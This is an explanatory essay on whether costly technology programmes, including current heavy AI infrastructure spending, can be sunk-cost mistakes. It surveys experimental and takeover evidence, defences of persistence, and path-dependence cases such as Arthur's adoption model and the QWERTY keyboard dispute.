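# Can a costly AI research programme be a sunk-cost mistake? How technology paths are judged, kept and abandoned

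## What is a sunk-cost mistake in a technology programme?

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. Economics textbooks teach that sunk costs should not affect what to do next, because they stay the same whatever anyone decides. The sunk-cost mistake is to continue a project because of what has already been spent on it, when its prospects alone would not justify spending more. People and organisations often make this mistake, which is nicknamed the "Concorde fallacy" after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding once its commercial case had collapsed.

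Large technology programmes face accusations of sunk-cost mistakes more than most undertakings, because their sponsors spend heavily for years before anyone can use the result. Artificial intelligence faces them on an unusual scale. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had committed at least $600 billion to American data centres and infrastructure through 2028. Outsiders may suspect that companies spending such sums on an uncertain technology are continuing only because they have already spent so much. They may be right, but the size of the spending is not enough to show it.

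Much of the research on sunk costs concerns purchases like theatre tickets, where the buyer has paid in full and only has to decide whether to go. A technology programme instead involves what Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, call a progress decision. A sponsor invests a first sum, later gets information that was not available at the start, and must then either pay again or abandon the project and lose everything invested so far.

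### The forward-looking rule

The textbook rule is to continue a programme only if the expected value still to come, minus the remaining cost, exceeds the value of the best alternative use of the same resources, which economists call the opportunity cost. Suppose that finishing would succeed with probability *p*, would yield a result worth *V* and would cost a further *C*, and that the best alternative would bring a net gain of *A*. The sponsor should continue only when *pV* − *C* > *A*. The sum already spent is not part of the inequality. *The Green Book 2026*, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, requires officials to leave out sunk costs and weigh only the costs and benefits of decisions still to come.

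Suppose a sponsor has spent 70 million on a project that will certainly be finished with another 30 million, and the finished product will be worth 40 million. The project as a whole will lose 60 million. If the only alternative is to abandon it, the sponsor should still finish it, because the remaining work costs 30 million and produces something worth 40 million. Now suppose the sponsor discovers another way to get the same 40 million of value for 10 million. Switching would gain 30 million, compared with 10 million from finishing the old project, so the sponsor should switch, even though the old project would have been worth finishing without this alternative.

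| Choice today | Gain from today on | Result of the whole venture |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −70 |
| Finish the old project | 40 − 30 = +10 | −60 |
| Switch to the rival route | 40 − 10 = +30 | −40 |

The 70 lowers every figure in the last column by the same amount, so the three choices rank the same in both columns. Past spending distorts the comparison only when it is not charged equally to every option. Charging it to just one option can bias the decision for or against continuing.

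The familiar mistake is to count money already spent as a cost of leaving a project, although staying does not recover it either. A sponsor who has spent 70 on a project and finishes it so that the 70 "will not go to waste" makes this mistake, and gives up the 20 that switching would have gained. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) opens with two American senators who argued this way about the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in November 1981. Senator Denton said that to end a project which had absorbed $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Senator Sasser spoke of "a serious waste of funds already invested". In these remarks, neither senator considered whether the finished waterway would be worth the remaining cost. Arkes and Blumer concede that supporters of the project may have had other motives, but the senators evidently thought this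 argument was the most likely to persuade.

The opposite error, cancelling a programme because of money already spent, gets less attention. A new minister or chief executive sees that the whole venture will lose 60 and cancels it, which increases the loss to 70. Macmillan's textbook passage *Sunk Costs* describes an owner who has already spent $250 on a car that needs a further $1,500 of repairs, while a replacement would cost $1,600. Adding the $250 to the repair bill makes repair look more expensive, at $1,750. But the $250 is gone in either case, so repair is cheaper by $100. Programmes with scandalous histories run the same risk, because people may count past overruns against benefits that are still to come.

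A sponsor deciding whether to continue should ignore the 70 already spent, but not what it bought, which is a project that needs only 30 more. In *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, the philosopher Ryan Doody (2020) offers a test that allows for this. A person honours sunk costs, in his phrase, by continuing when they would have chosen otherwise had the money never been spent and everything else been the same. A half-built project should therefore be compared with the same half-built project acquired for nothing, not with a project that hasn't been started. A sponsor who got it free would still pay 30 to obtain 40, so finishing it is no sign of honouring sunk costs. But a sponsor who would take the rival route if the project had been free, and continues only because it paid 70, is honouring sunk costs.

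Not everything a programme has already paid for is a sunk cost, because some of it can be sold or reused. *The Green Book 2026* requires officials to count the opportunity cost of continuing to use resources they own. If the half-built project could be sold for 15, only 55 of the 70 already spent is sunk. If there is no rival route, selling now brings in 15 and finishing gains 10, so the sponsor should sell. Computer chips and power connections are also reusable. A company can switch them from one kind of AI model to another or rent them out, but it cannot recover the salaries it paid to people who built a model that nobody now uses.

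Past spending can also be evidence about whether a project will succeed. In *Interrogating the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Story points out that a firm that has put a great deal into a fruitless project would be foolish to forget it, because the failures bear on whether the next payment will be fruitless too. The example above assumed that completion was certain. With a result worth 40 and a remaining bill of 30, the expected gain falls to zero once the chance of success drops to three in four. If the engineers have already promised twice that one last payment of 30 would be enough, the chance may be lower still. Past spending then counts against continuing, whereas the senators used it as a reason to continue.

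### Projects and paths

A project like the one in the example has a sponsor and a defined end, but most arguments about AI concern something larger, a technology path, which is a line of development built on one basic approach, with the skills, equipment and institutions that grow around it. Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, describe how the engineers in a field come to share a view of how to do things. They often also share a basic template for the product, which they then improve on a few dimensions, such as speed, range and take-off weight for aircraft. Learning on such a path is local, because people look for improvements close to the techniques they already use, and cumulative, because each improvement builds on earlier ones.

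The current path in AI is based on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. Its typical strategy is scaling, which means increasing computing power, data and model size while keeping the same basic method. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) attributes the rise of deep learning to a combination of suitable algorithms, large data sets and graphics processors, and describes how models, development tools, benchmarks and engineers' skills have since begun to reinforce one another.

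Experience complicates the rule, because each year on a path tends to make the next step cheaper and better understood. *C* therefore falls for the established approach, while a rival's cost and value remain guesses because nobody has paid to find out. Staying may then be the right choice on future costs and benefits alone, though to outsiders it will look the same as a refusal to admit waste. Firms, governments and individual researchers also each face their own version of the inequality, with their own *V* and *A*, and a path can persist for decades without any of them making an error.

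### Four kinds of wrong turn

People who call a programme a wrong turn may mean any of four things, each of which can be shown by changing one number in the example.

The programme may be unable to reach its goal, in which case *p* is close to zero and even a small remaining cost is not worth paying. It may also reach its goal and still lose money. If finishing costs 30 and the product turns out to be worth 25 to its owner, finishing loses 5, however well the product works. The economist Storm, a critic of the American boom in AI infrastructure, says the industry hopes both that scaling will lead to machine superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (a system with human-level ability across the board) and that the owners will recoup their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips) with a good return. Storm expects the boom to end badly.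 Either hope can fail without the other. Builders of a technology can deliver everything they promised and still lose money, for instance because competition passes most of the benefit to customers.

A programme may also crowd out a better route. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the project itself, because the number that changes is *A*. It is the hardest failing to detect, since the better route may exist only as a few neglected papers. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for signs of this crowding out in 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They measured how unevenly the papers' keywords were distributed, on a scale where 0 means perfectly even. The figure hardly changed for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when researchers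 introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. About 54% of the 918,862 moves researchers made between subfields over the whole period ended in AI.

That is good evidence that attention has narrowed, but much weaker evidence that the narrowing was a mistake, because counts of papers don't show what the abandoned topics would have yielded. Lu and colleagues accept that concentrating on a winning approach can be efficient, but they worry that it uses up the variety of ideas needed to build the next one.

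Finally, a programme may work and still do harm. Suppose that finishing the project in the example gives its owner the full 40 but imposes a cost of 15 on other people. The owner still gains 10, but society loses 5. *The Green Book 2026* distinguishes these two kinds of cost for public works. The state pays for construction, while the disruption to local shops and the greenhouse gases are costs to society that never appear in the state's budget. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, reports that companies mostly apply AI to small improvements in existing industries, many of them unsustainable, and so may prolong those industries, in which case better technology does more harm.

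Evidence on one of these questions does not answer the others. An AI system that passes a very hard test gives reason to think the technology works, but the result does not show whether the owners will earn a return, what else the money could have bought, or who bears the side effects. Similarly, a crash in the share prices of AI companies would not show that the technology does not work.

### When persistence is the mistake

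None of these four failings is by itself a sunk-cost mistake. A programme is a sunk-cost mistake only if its prospects no longer justify continuing and people continue because of past spending. Outsiders can often make a fair estimate of the prospects, but they seldom have direct evidence of why people continue.

People also keep funding failing projects for reasons besides past spending. Management scholars use the term escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action after bad news about it, whatever their motive. Kelly and Milkman list several motives in *Escalation of Commitment*. Decision makers want to prove to themselves that the original choice was sound, or fear that others will think them inconsistent. They notice the evidence in their favour and overlook the rest. Near the end of a project, the wish to finish it can displace its original purpose. Past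 spending strengthens some of these motives, but a director might keep a doomed laboratory open to protect a reputation even if it had cost almost nothing. Kelly and Milkman also observe that putting more into a failing venture is often the best course, and they use the term escalation only when objective evidence indicates otherwise.

Losing a bet is not a sunk-cost mistake either. At the start of the example, the project was going to cost 100 in all. Suppose the sponsor had good evidence then that the product was equally likely to be worth 240 or 40. The expected value was 140, so starting was sensible, but the product turned out to be worth 40. Doody calls this kind of outcome diachronic misfortune, meaning that a different series of choices would have ended better, and he stresses that it can happen to someone who chose rationally at every step. A rash first investment, made on poor evidence,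 is a mistake, but not a sunk-cost mistake, because nobody has sunk anything yet.

Even persistence through repeated failure is weak evidence of a sunk-cost mistake. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) presents an economic model of a researcher who learns from each failure and can adjust how hard to search. In that model, it can be optimal never to stop if effort can shrink over time, though the search may well look excessive to an outside observer. This suggests tracking how a programme's intensity changes, as well as whether it is still running. The result depends on the researcher being free to scale the work down, which a firm halfway through building a data centre may not be able to do.

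In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a forward-looking argument for very heavy spending. Fortune reported that he granted Meta might end up "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars", but held that building too slowly was the greater risk if superintelligence proved possible. He may be wrong about the odds, or about what Meta would lose by arriving late, and a critic has to dispute those estimates. The money already spent is not an objection to the argument, since Zuckerberg could have made it before Meta had spent anything.

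## Do past costs really sway decisions, and is that always wrong?

A chief executive can give a forward-looking argument for spending and still be swayed by what the company has already spent. Outsiders cannot see this influence directly, so researchers vary the past spending, try to keep the prospects the same, and check whether people decide differently.

### Imagined money

In the best-known test, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a radar-proof plane that was much faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last tenth of the money. Other students read about the same rival plane, but were told that their company had spent nothing so far and that an employee was proposing to use its last $1 million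 of research funds to develop a radar-proof plane. Only 10 of 60 agreed.

The gap is large, but the two groups did not face exactly the same choice. The first group could finish a $10 million plane by spending the last $1 million, while the second would get only what $1 million could build from scratch. Arkes and Blumer saw part of this problem and ran a version in which the new plane would cost $10 million. Again 10 of 60 agreed, but this version raised the price as well as the quality of the plane. No group was given a nine-tenths-finished plane for free, as Doody's test requires. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the sensible thought that finishing a plane is cheaper than starting one. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a finished plane that is slower and less economical than its rival would be hard to sell.

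Students who imagined having already spent the money also put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 in 100, compared with 34 in 100 among those who had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led people to continue or they adopted it to justify continuing.

Arkes and Blumer's ski-trip question comes closer to a pure test. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 trip and a $50 trip for the same weekend, could return neither, and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Even so, 33 of 61 chose the $100 trip. In a later version, a radio station gave them both trips for free, and 44 of 86 still chose the $100 one. Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about whether having one's own money at stake matters, because personal commitment is hard to vary in a questionnaire. The students may also have been attracted by the higher price, with payment having little effect.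 Teaching did not help. When an economics professor put the original question to 61 students who had covered sunk costs that semester, a third chose the expensive trip, about the same share as among psychology students who had never taken economics.

Arkes and Blumer also tested people who were spending their own money. They randomly assigned the first 60 people who bought season tickets at the Ohio University Theater to pay the normal $15, get $2 off or get $7 off. They excluded six people who were buying as couples, which left groups of 18, 19 and 17. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 for those who saved $2 and 3.29 for those who saved $7. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

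This famous experiment is weak evidence. The groups were very small, and the early difference is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. Saving $7 made no more difference than saving $2. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, add that a higher price may have led buyers to expect better plays.

In another classic experiment, published in 1976, the management scholar Barry Staw found that business students who felt responsible for a failed investment put more money into the same option than students whose earlier choice had succeeded. The common advice to replace the manager who started a failing project is based on this idea, but the finding has not replicated well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat the experiment, lists one mixed result and one failure.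 In the failed attempt, Białek and colleagues tested 365 people, who simply put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's result.

Roth and colleagues provide firmer evidence, at least for imagined decisions, by pooling 100 measured effects. The average effect was about half a standard deviation. On the usual assumptions, this means a typical person with high sunk costs is more inclined to persist than roughly 69% of people with low or no sunk costs. The average was 0.58 for using things people had already paid for and 0.44 for continuing projects, a difference that could be due to chance. A ticket-holder's urge to use the ticket fades as the payment gets further in the past, but the effect on projects was larger when there was a long delay between the first investment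 and the next decision. That is worrying for programmes that run for years, though delay in a project is hard to separate from the extra effort people put in meanwhile.

Software projects may be especially prone to the sunk cost effect. Wang and Keil (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation*, pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger when the imagined project involved information technology. A fuller account, *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, suggests this may be because software is intangible, so managers struggle to judge how much of the work is done and may believe for a long time that a project is 90% complete. This is plausible, but the 20 experiments also differed in other ways, and their results varied by more than chance would produce.

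### Real money

Most of these studies asked people what they would do. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, paid participants according to their choices and found the opposite effect. Participants made a first investment in a project and then decided whether to make a second one to complete it. The more they had already invested, the less likely they were to continue. The same researchers found the usual bias in hypothetical scenarios. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Still in search of the sunk cost bias* (2020), even people who showed a strong bias in those scenarios reversed it when they could lose money. Being responsible for the first investment made no difference.

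Negrini and colleagues think that people who dislike risk and losses, and who judge each project in isolation, may become more cautious after a large outlay. That is still a response to a sunk cost, but it leads them to stop too soon. A critic who assumes that past spending always pushes people to continue could therefore be wrong about the direction of its effect as well as the size.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested for the more familiar effect with 1,806 people, who earned some money and then paid to enter a dull game of counting zeros, which they could leave at any time. The price was randomly set at $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Everyone knew the possible prices beforehand, so a high price revealed nothing about the game. People played for just under 14 minutes on average, and those who paid $2.50 played about 1.1 minutes longer than those who paid $0.50. This difference was 0.09 standard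 deviations, less than a fifth of the average effect in Roth and colleagues' analysis, and on the simplest test it narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

The same team then used a browser extension to make YouTube viewers wait zero, five (the usual time) or ten seconds before they could skip an advertisement. If sunk costs sway people, those who wait longer should watch more of the video. Across 11,328 videos, the wait had no significant overall effect on viewing time, partly because longer waits made more people give up before the video started. Earlier trials that varied what people paid for water purifier in Zambia, for mosquito nets and for extra tutorials had found no sunk-cost effect either, though a study of poor schools in Ecuador found higher attendance where pupils had to pay for their uniforms.

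These results show that the dramatic figures from the imaginary aeroplane scenario are a poor guide to how strongly sunk costs sway people who bear the consequences of their decisions. They don't show that large organisations ignore sunk costs, because someone who has paid $2.50 to count zeros doesn't have to justify the decision to colleagues or protect a career.

### Companies that paid more by accident

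The question is hard to study in real firms, because a buyer who pays a high price usually expects a lot from the purchase and would hold on to it longer for that reason alone. Guenzel's *In Too Deep* (2025) avoids this problem by studying company takeovers whose price changed after the buyer had signed.

Companies often pay for a takeover with their own shares. In a deal with a fixed exchange ratio, the two sides sign a binding contract that sets the number of shares, and the deal closes some months later. Suppose the buyer promises two million shares when each is worth $50, a price of $100 million. If a rising stock market lifts the buyer's shares to $55 before closing, the buyer pays $110 million for the same business. The extra $10 million is not evidence that the buyer expected more from the deal or that the business is better. It also doesn't reduce the buyer's cash, because the buyer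 pays in shares.

The buyer's share price might rise for reasons connected with the takeover. Guenzel therefore counted only the change that movements in the whole market would predict, given how closely the buyer's industry follows the market, and subtracted the normal upward drift of share prices. The 2020 working paper of *In Too Deep* covers 558 American acquisitions made since 1980, with a median price of $99 million. In half of them the buyer later sold or spun off the business, and the other half were similar deals in which it did not. The average gap between signing and closing was 105 days.

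Firms that had paid more by accident were slower to sell the businesses they had acquired. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of these accidental cost changes cut the divestiture rate by 8 to 9%, so about 91 or 92 sales took place for every 100 that otherwise would have. The effect is moderate. By comparison, the divestiture rate rose by nearly half when the acquired business's industry was in financial distress.

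Stock market movements might affect later sales other than by changing the price paid, so Guenzel ran two checks. One used market movements just after closing, when they could no longer alter the price. The other used deals with a fixed dollar price, in which the number of shares adjusts to keep the cost the same. Market movements did not predict later sales in either case, which makes such an effect unlikely.

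The effect was strongest while the chief executive who made the deal was still in office. Among businesses that firms eventually divested, the same rise in cost cut the rate by 13% under that executive and by 7% under a successor, and the second figure is barely distinguishable from zero. Guenzel concludes that the attachment is largely personal, which fits Staw's original idea better than the laboratory results of Negrini and colleagues do. Guenzel also allows that boards may consider past cost when judging a manager, in which case the executive may be responding to the board's bias.

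Holding on seems to have cost the typical firm around $10 million. Guenzel estimated when firms would have sold if the price had not risen, and found that they waited an average of 87 days longer (median 38). During that time their shares did 3.8% worse than their industries', mostly in firms where the unwanted business was a large part of the whole. The loss estimate depends on a reconstructed sale date, so it is less secure than the main result.

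Guenzel's study is the best evidence that experienced managers let sunk costs sway them when large sums are at stake. But it isolates one price shock, whereas the sponsor of a technology programme pays in stages, receives news between payments and usually makes public promises along the way. The delay in abandoning such a programme could be much longer than a few months, but we cannot tell from the takeover data how long.

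### Other people's effort

Several recent experiments suggest that past costs sway people even when someone else paid them, so a new chief executive or minister may still be influenced by a predecessor's spending. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* reports eight experiments, with 6,076 participants, in which people altered their choices in response to other people's past investments.

People are usually thought to act on sunk costs because they hate waste or want to justify their own earlier choice. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* reports four experiments, with 1,481 people, that removed both motives. Another person had made the earlier effort, and that effort could serve a new goal, so abandoning the plan would waste nothing. Participants still persisted more when the other person had put in effort, and in one experiment they persisted more than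 when the effort was their own. A further experiment suggested that they were responding to what they thought others expected of them.

Most of this work uses imagined situations, but *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes two experiments in which participants carried out a real task. They persisted more when they or a partner had already put in effort, and when they believed that the partner could see their decision. The researchers had not predicted the effect of being seen, so it needs a separate test, but it agrees with other evidence. Across three studies in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, Mattei (2026) found that escalation fades when there is no audience and no obligation to anyone. Mattei also reports that voters reward decision-makers who stay committed.

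This helps explain the two senators' speeches about the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway. A politician who understands sunk costs may still argue from them if voters find the argument attractive. It also means that a programme with many contributors and a large audience may be harder to stop than a private one that cost the same.

### Defences of persistence

Continuing after heavy spending can be reasonable, because past spending may have lowered the remaining cost, as with the half-built project in the earlier example. A person, firm or state that continues for this reason is not honouring sunk costs.

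Past spending can also leave too little money to switch to a better project. A sponsor with a fixed budget of 100 who has spent 70 can afford the last 30 on the old project, but not a better one that costs 50. Guenzel considers this explanation but rejects it for takeovers, because the price shock did not affect the buyers' cash. A lack of money is a good reason for a household or a small laboratory to continue with an old project. It applies less often to large companies and governments, which can usually borrow for a project that is clearly better.

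#### Past effort as evidence

The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argued in 2010 that reacting to sunk costs is often rational, partly because past effort carries information about how close success is. Depending on the kind of project, more past effort can suggest that success is nearer or further away.

Imagine two projects, each funded in payments of 1. The first is certain to succeed within ten payments, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the one that completes it. The second has an even chance of being impossible. If it is possible, each payment has a one-in-five chance of success, however many have failed before. The first payment has a 10% chance of success in both projects.

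| Failed payments so far | Chance that the next succeeds: project certain to end | Chance that the next succeeds: project that may be impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 13% | 8% |
| 5 | 20% | 5% |
| 9 | 100% | 2% |

If success is worth 12, the sponsor of the first project should keep paying through nine failures. The sponsor of the second should stop after two, because an 8% chance of 12 is worth less than the 1 it costs, and the odds get worse with each further failure. Two sponsors with the same record of spending and failure can therefore face opposite decisions, where one should continue and the other should stop.

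This defence applies to people, firms and states alike, because the evidence is the same whoever is paying. But it holds only if there is reason to believe that the project is of the first kind. A tunnel of known length through known rock is a fair example. Research on an unsolved problem often isn't, because nobody can put an upper limit on what success will cost. The people running the work are also badly placed to judge, as the inflated success estimates for the radar-blank plane suggest. The defence fails altogether for Guenzel's takeovers, because a rise in the stock market is not evidence of whether the acquired business will do well.

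#### Reputation and a coherent story

Doody defends something closer to the bias itself, arguing that people feel pressure to carry on when doing so lets them tell a plausible and flattering story about their own choices. Someone who has bought an opera ticket and no longer feels like going will often feel some pressure to go, because going fits a story in which buying the ticket was not an error. Nobody burns down a house to get some value out of the fire insurance. Similarly, a customer who is mistakenly given a ticket instead of $100 in change, and notices too late, feels no pressure to go, although the money is just as lost.

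Doody thinks it is reasonable to want to tell such a story because people depend on one another and need to appear understandable and reliable to possible partners. Someone who keeps dropping what they started looks like a poor teammate. The recent experiments on observation and other people's effort give this account some support. Doody adds the condition that other considerations must not outweigh this desire.

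The defence works for a person deciding whether to spend an evening at the opera, because the person who gains the reputation also has to sit through the performance. In a company, the manager gains the reputation while the shareholders pay for it, and the story that protects the manager hides a failure the shareholders would want to know about. Economists have long recognised that managers may delay a sale because quitting would reveal poor judgement, but that explains the manager's conduct without making it good for the firm.

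Elected officials are in much the same position, and what Mattei found about voters makes the temptation stronger. But a state can have a legitimate interest separate from the official's. If cancelling a joint programme would make other governments less willing to sign the next agreement, the decision should take that future harm into account. The official should then give the public an estimate of how large the harm is.

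#### Giving past sacrifice its meaning

In 2004 the philosopher Thomas Kelly offered a different defence, arguing that what people do later can change the significance of what they or others did earlier. A daughter who completes her father's unfinished book makes his years of work part of a success. If she cares about that, her wish is no less rational than a wish for money or comfort, and the years he spent are what give her a reason to go on.

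Kelly's argument is strong when the sacrifice is a life or a life's work, but weak when it is money, since few people feel that lost money deserves redemption. It also needs a realistic prospect of success, because a second failure would redeem nothing. The argument can also reinforce itself. Arkes and Blumer recall that some people opposed ending the Vietnam War short of total victory because the dead would then have died for nothing. Every further death strengthens that argument, so it always favours continuing, however bad the prospects become.

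Individuals may choose to bear further losses to honour past ones, but a company's shareholders have seldom agreed to pay to prove its engineers right. A state has a better claim to act on behalf of a shared past, but it would be asking some citizens to bear new losses to honour the losses of others, and it should at least ask them openly. A technology programme can often honour the work more cheaply by publishing the results and letting other projects use them.

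#### Choices between options that cannot be ranked

Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie defend persistence when neither of two options is better and the two are not exactly equal. For example, a government may be unable to rank a space telescope against a national network of hospices. Making the telescope slightly cheaper might not settle the choice, as it would if the two were equal.

In such cases, treating each decision afresh can lead to a worse result. Suppose the government starts the telescope, then moves its money to the hospices, which is permissible because neither option is better. Later it moves the money back, but some of the budget has gone, so the telescope is now smaller. Each step was acceptable on its own, but the government ends up with something worse than the telescope it first chose. Sticking with the original choice avoids this.

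Governments have the strongest claim to this defence, because they often have to compare goods with no common measure. A person choosing between careers can use it too. A company that exists to earn a return seldom can, because it can compare its options in money. The defence no longer applies to any of them once an alternative is clearly better. Because it is a reason to keep to a choice, not to recover money already spent, spending the first billion adds no reason to continue beyond the original decision, except by raising the cost of a reversal.

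Some people turn the bias to their advantage. Doody cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument that someone who knows they honour sunk costs can use the habit for self-control, for example by buying an expensive gym membership to make themselves exercise. A government can do something similar by signing contracts and making promises that its successors will find painful to break, but this mostly binds people who had no part in the choice.

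## How does a technology become hard to abandon?

An industry can stay with an inferior technology even when everyone in it ignores past spending. Each buyer picks the established option because it is better for them when so many others have already chosen it. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of earlier, sometimes accidental, events. Path dependence becomes lock-in when switching costs so much that the old technology persists even if a better one exists.

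### Arthur's adoption model

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of this process and published its best-known version in 1989. His earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), describes a queue of buyers who must each replace a worn-out machine with one of two new technologies, A or B. Buyers cannot wait, and nobody owns either technology, so no seller can cut prices to win customers. Each buyer knows what both technologies are worth when they buy, and keeps the machine they choose. Half the buyers, the R-types, start out preferring A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each purchase makes the chosen technology more valuable to later buyers.

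The numbers below are illustrative and combine two cases Arthur treated separately, one in which buyers have different tastes and one in which technologies improve at different rates. Before anyone has bought either technology, R-types value A at 10 and B at 8, and S-types value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier buyer of A adds 0.5 to A's value, and each earlier buyer of B adds 0.8 to B's value.

Suppose the first five buyers happen to be R-types, who all choose A. The sixth is an S-type, who would now get 8 + (5 × 0.5) = 10.5 from A and only 10 from B, and so also chooses A. Each purchase raises A's payoff further, so every later buyer of either type chooses A.

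| Earlier buyers, all on the same technology | Next R-type gets from A | Next S-type gets from A | Next R-type gets from B | Next S-type gets from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 12 | 14 |
| 30 | 25 | 23 | 32 | 34 |

After 30 buyers have chosen A, the next R-type gets 25 from it and the next S-type gets 23. If all 30 had chosen B, the R-type would get 32 and the S-type 34. Even the R-types, who preferred A at the start, would have been better off if buyers had settled on B.

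If the first three buyers had been S-types, everyone would have chosen B. When the two types arrive in random order in this example, B, the better technology, wins about 84% of the time and A about 16%. An observer who knew every buyer's preferences could not predict which would win.

Nobody in the model honours sunk costs. The sixth buyer has spent nothing on A and chooses it because 10.5 is more than 10.

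Timing also matters in the model, because the subsidy needed to change the outcome grows as more people buy A. When only five people have bought A, a subsidy of just over 0.5 to a single S-type buyer is enough, because the next S-type would then get 10.8 from B and choose it without a subsidy. Once 30 people have bought A, the first subsidy would have to exceed 13. Even if every new buyer were an S-type, the sponsor would have to pay 17 of them, at a total cost of about 112, before anyone chose B without a subsidy.

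Switching to B may not be worth the cost. The 30 existing owners would gain nothing, since they keep the machines they have, and the next few dozen buyers would do worse on B than on A. If the two types of buyer keep arriving in equal numbers, the switch repays its cost only if more than about 100 buyers are still to come. An industry can therefore be right to keep a technology even if it would have been better off never adopting it.

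A technology can become more valuable as more people use it. Foxon (2002), in *Technological and institutional 'lock-in' as a barrier to sustainable innovation*, lists four reasons that Arthur identified. Makers spread their fixed costs over more units, and they learn to build the product better. Buyers grow more confident that it will last. Many products, such as telephones, are more useful when other people have compatible ones. Supporting equipment can have a similar effect, as chips that favour one kind of AI model do today.

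An old technology also has an advantage when a firm has already paid for the equipment, as with the half-built project in the earlier example. An old power station only has to cover its running costs, while a new one has to cover its construction as well. The advantage ends when the old station wears out.

### The keyboard dispute

The typewriter keyboard is the most famous example of lock-in. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), Christopher Sholes arrived at something close to the QWERTY layout by trial and error, while trying to stop the metal arms that printed the letters from jamming when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. At the start of the 1880s there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival makers soon sold typewriters that avoided the jamming problem, some with a layout that put the most useful letters in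 the middle row.

In the late 1880s, teachers began to offer touch typing, and they taught it on QWERTY keyboards. Offices that bought QWERTY machines could now find trained typists, and trainees who learned QWERTY could find machines to use. Makers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout, so between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

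David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". His evidence was a keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David wrote that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that the faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in 1990 and summarised their case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They tracked down the Navy report, which compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard with 18 who had further training on QWERTY. The report used different methods to measure the two groups' speeds, and Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that this cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. They also found testimony that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself.

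Liebowitz and Margolis put more trust in a test that Earle Strong ran for the American government in the 1950s. Ten typists trained on the new keyboard for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then kept training alongside ten matched typists who trained on QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved faster.

Strong's test was small, but it fits the decision facing an employer with trained typists, and it undermines the claim that retraining them would quickly pay for itself. It is weaker evidence about which keyboard a beginner should learn. Puffert's survey of the debate, *Path Dependence*, reports that the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6%, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%.

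New research has also weakened the idea that QWERTY was a poor design from the start. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, explain that a letter pair was likely to jam if its two printing arms sat side by side. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, such pairs occur 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY therefore suited the machines of the 1870s very well. This does not answer David's question of why it survived after typewriters no longer had the problem.

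### When is path dependence a mistake?

The dispute over the keyboard led to a broader one about what counts as an error. Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that path dependence is an economic error only if people could have known at the time that another path was better, and if switching to it would have cost less than it gained.

They doubt that avoidable errors of this kind are common, because somebody can usually profit by preventing them. Arthur's model rules this out by assuming that nobody owns the technologies. If a company had owned B in the example above, it could have given the sixth buyer a discount of just over 0.5 and earned the money back from later customers, who would pay more for the improved technology.

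The contest between Betamax and VHS video recorders supports them. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Under the simplest version of Arthur's model, that lead might have been decisive. But in 1977 the American company RCA began to sell VHS machines that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

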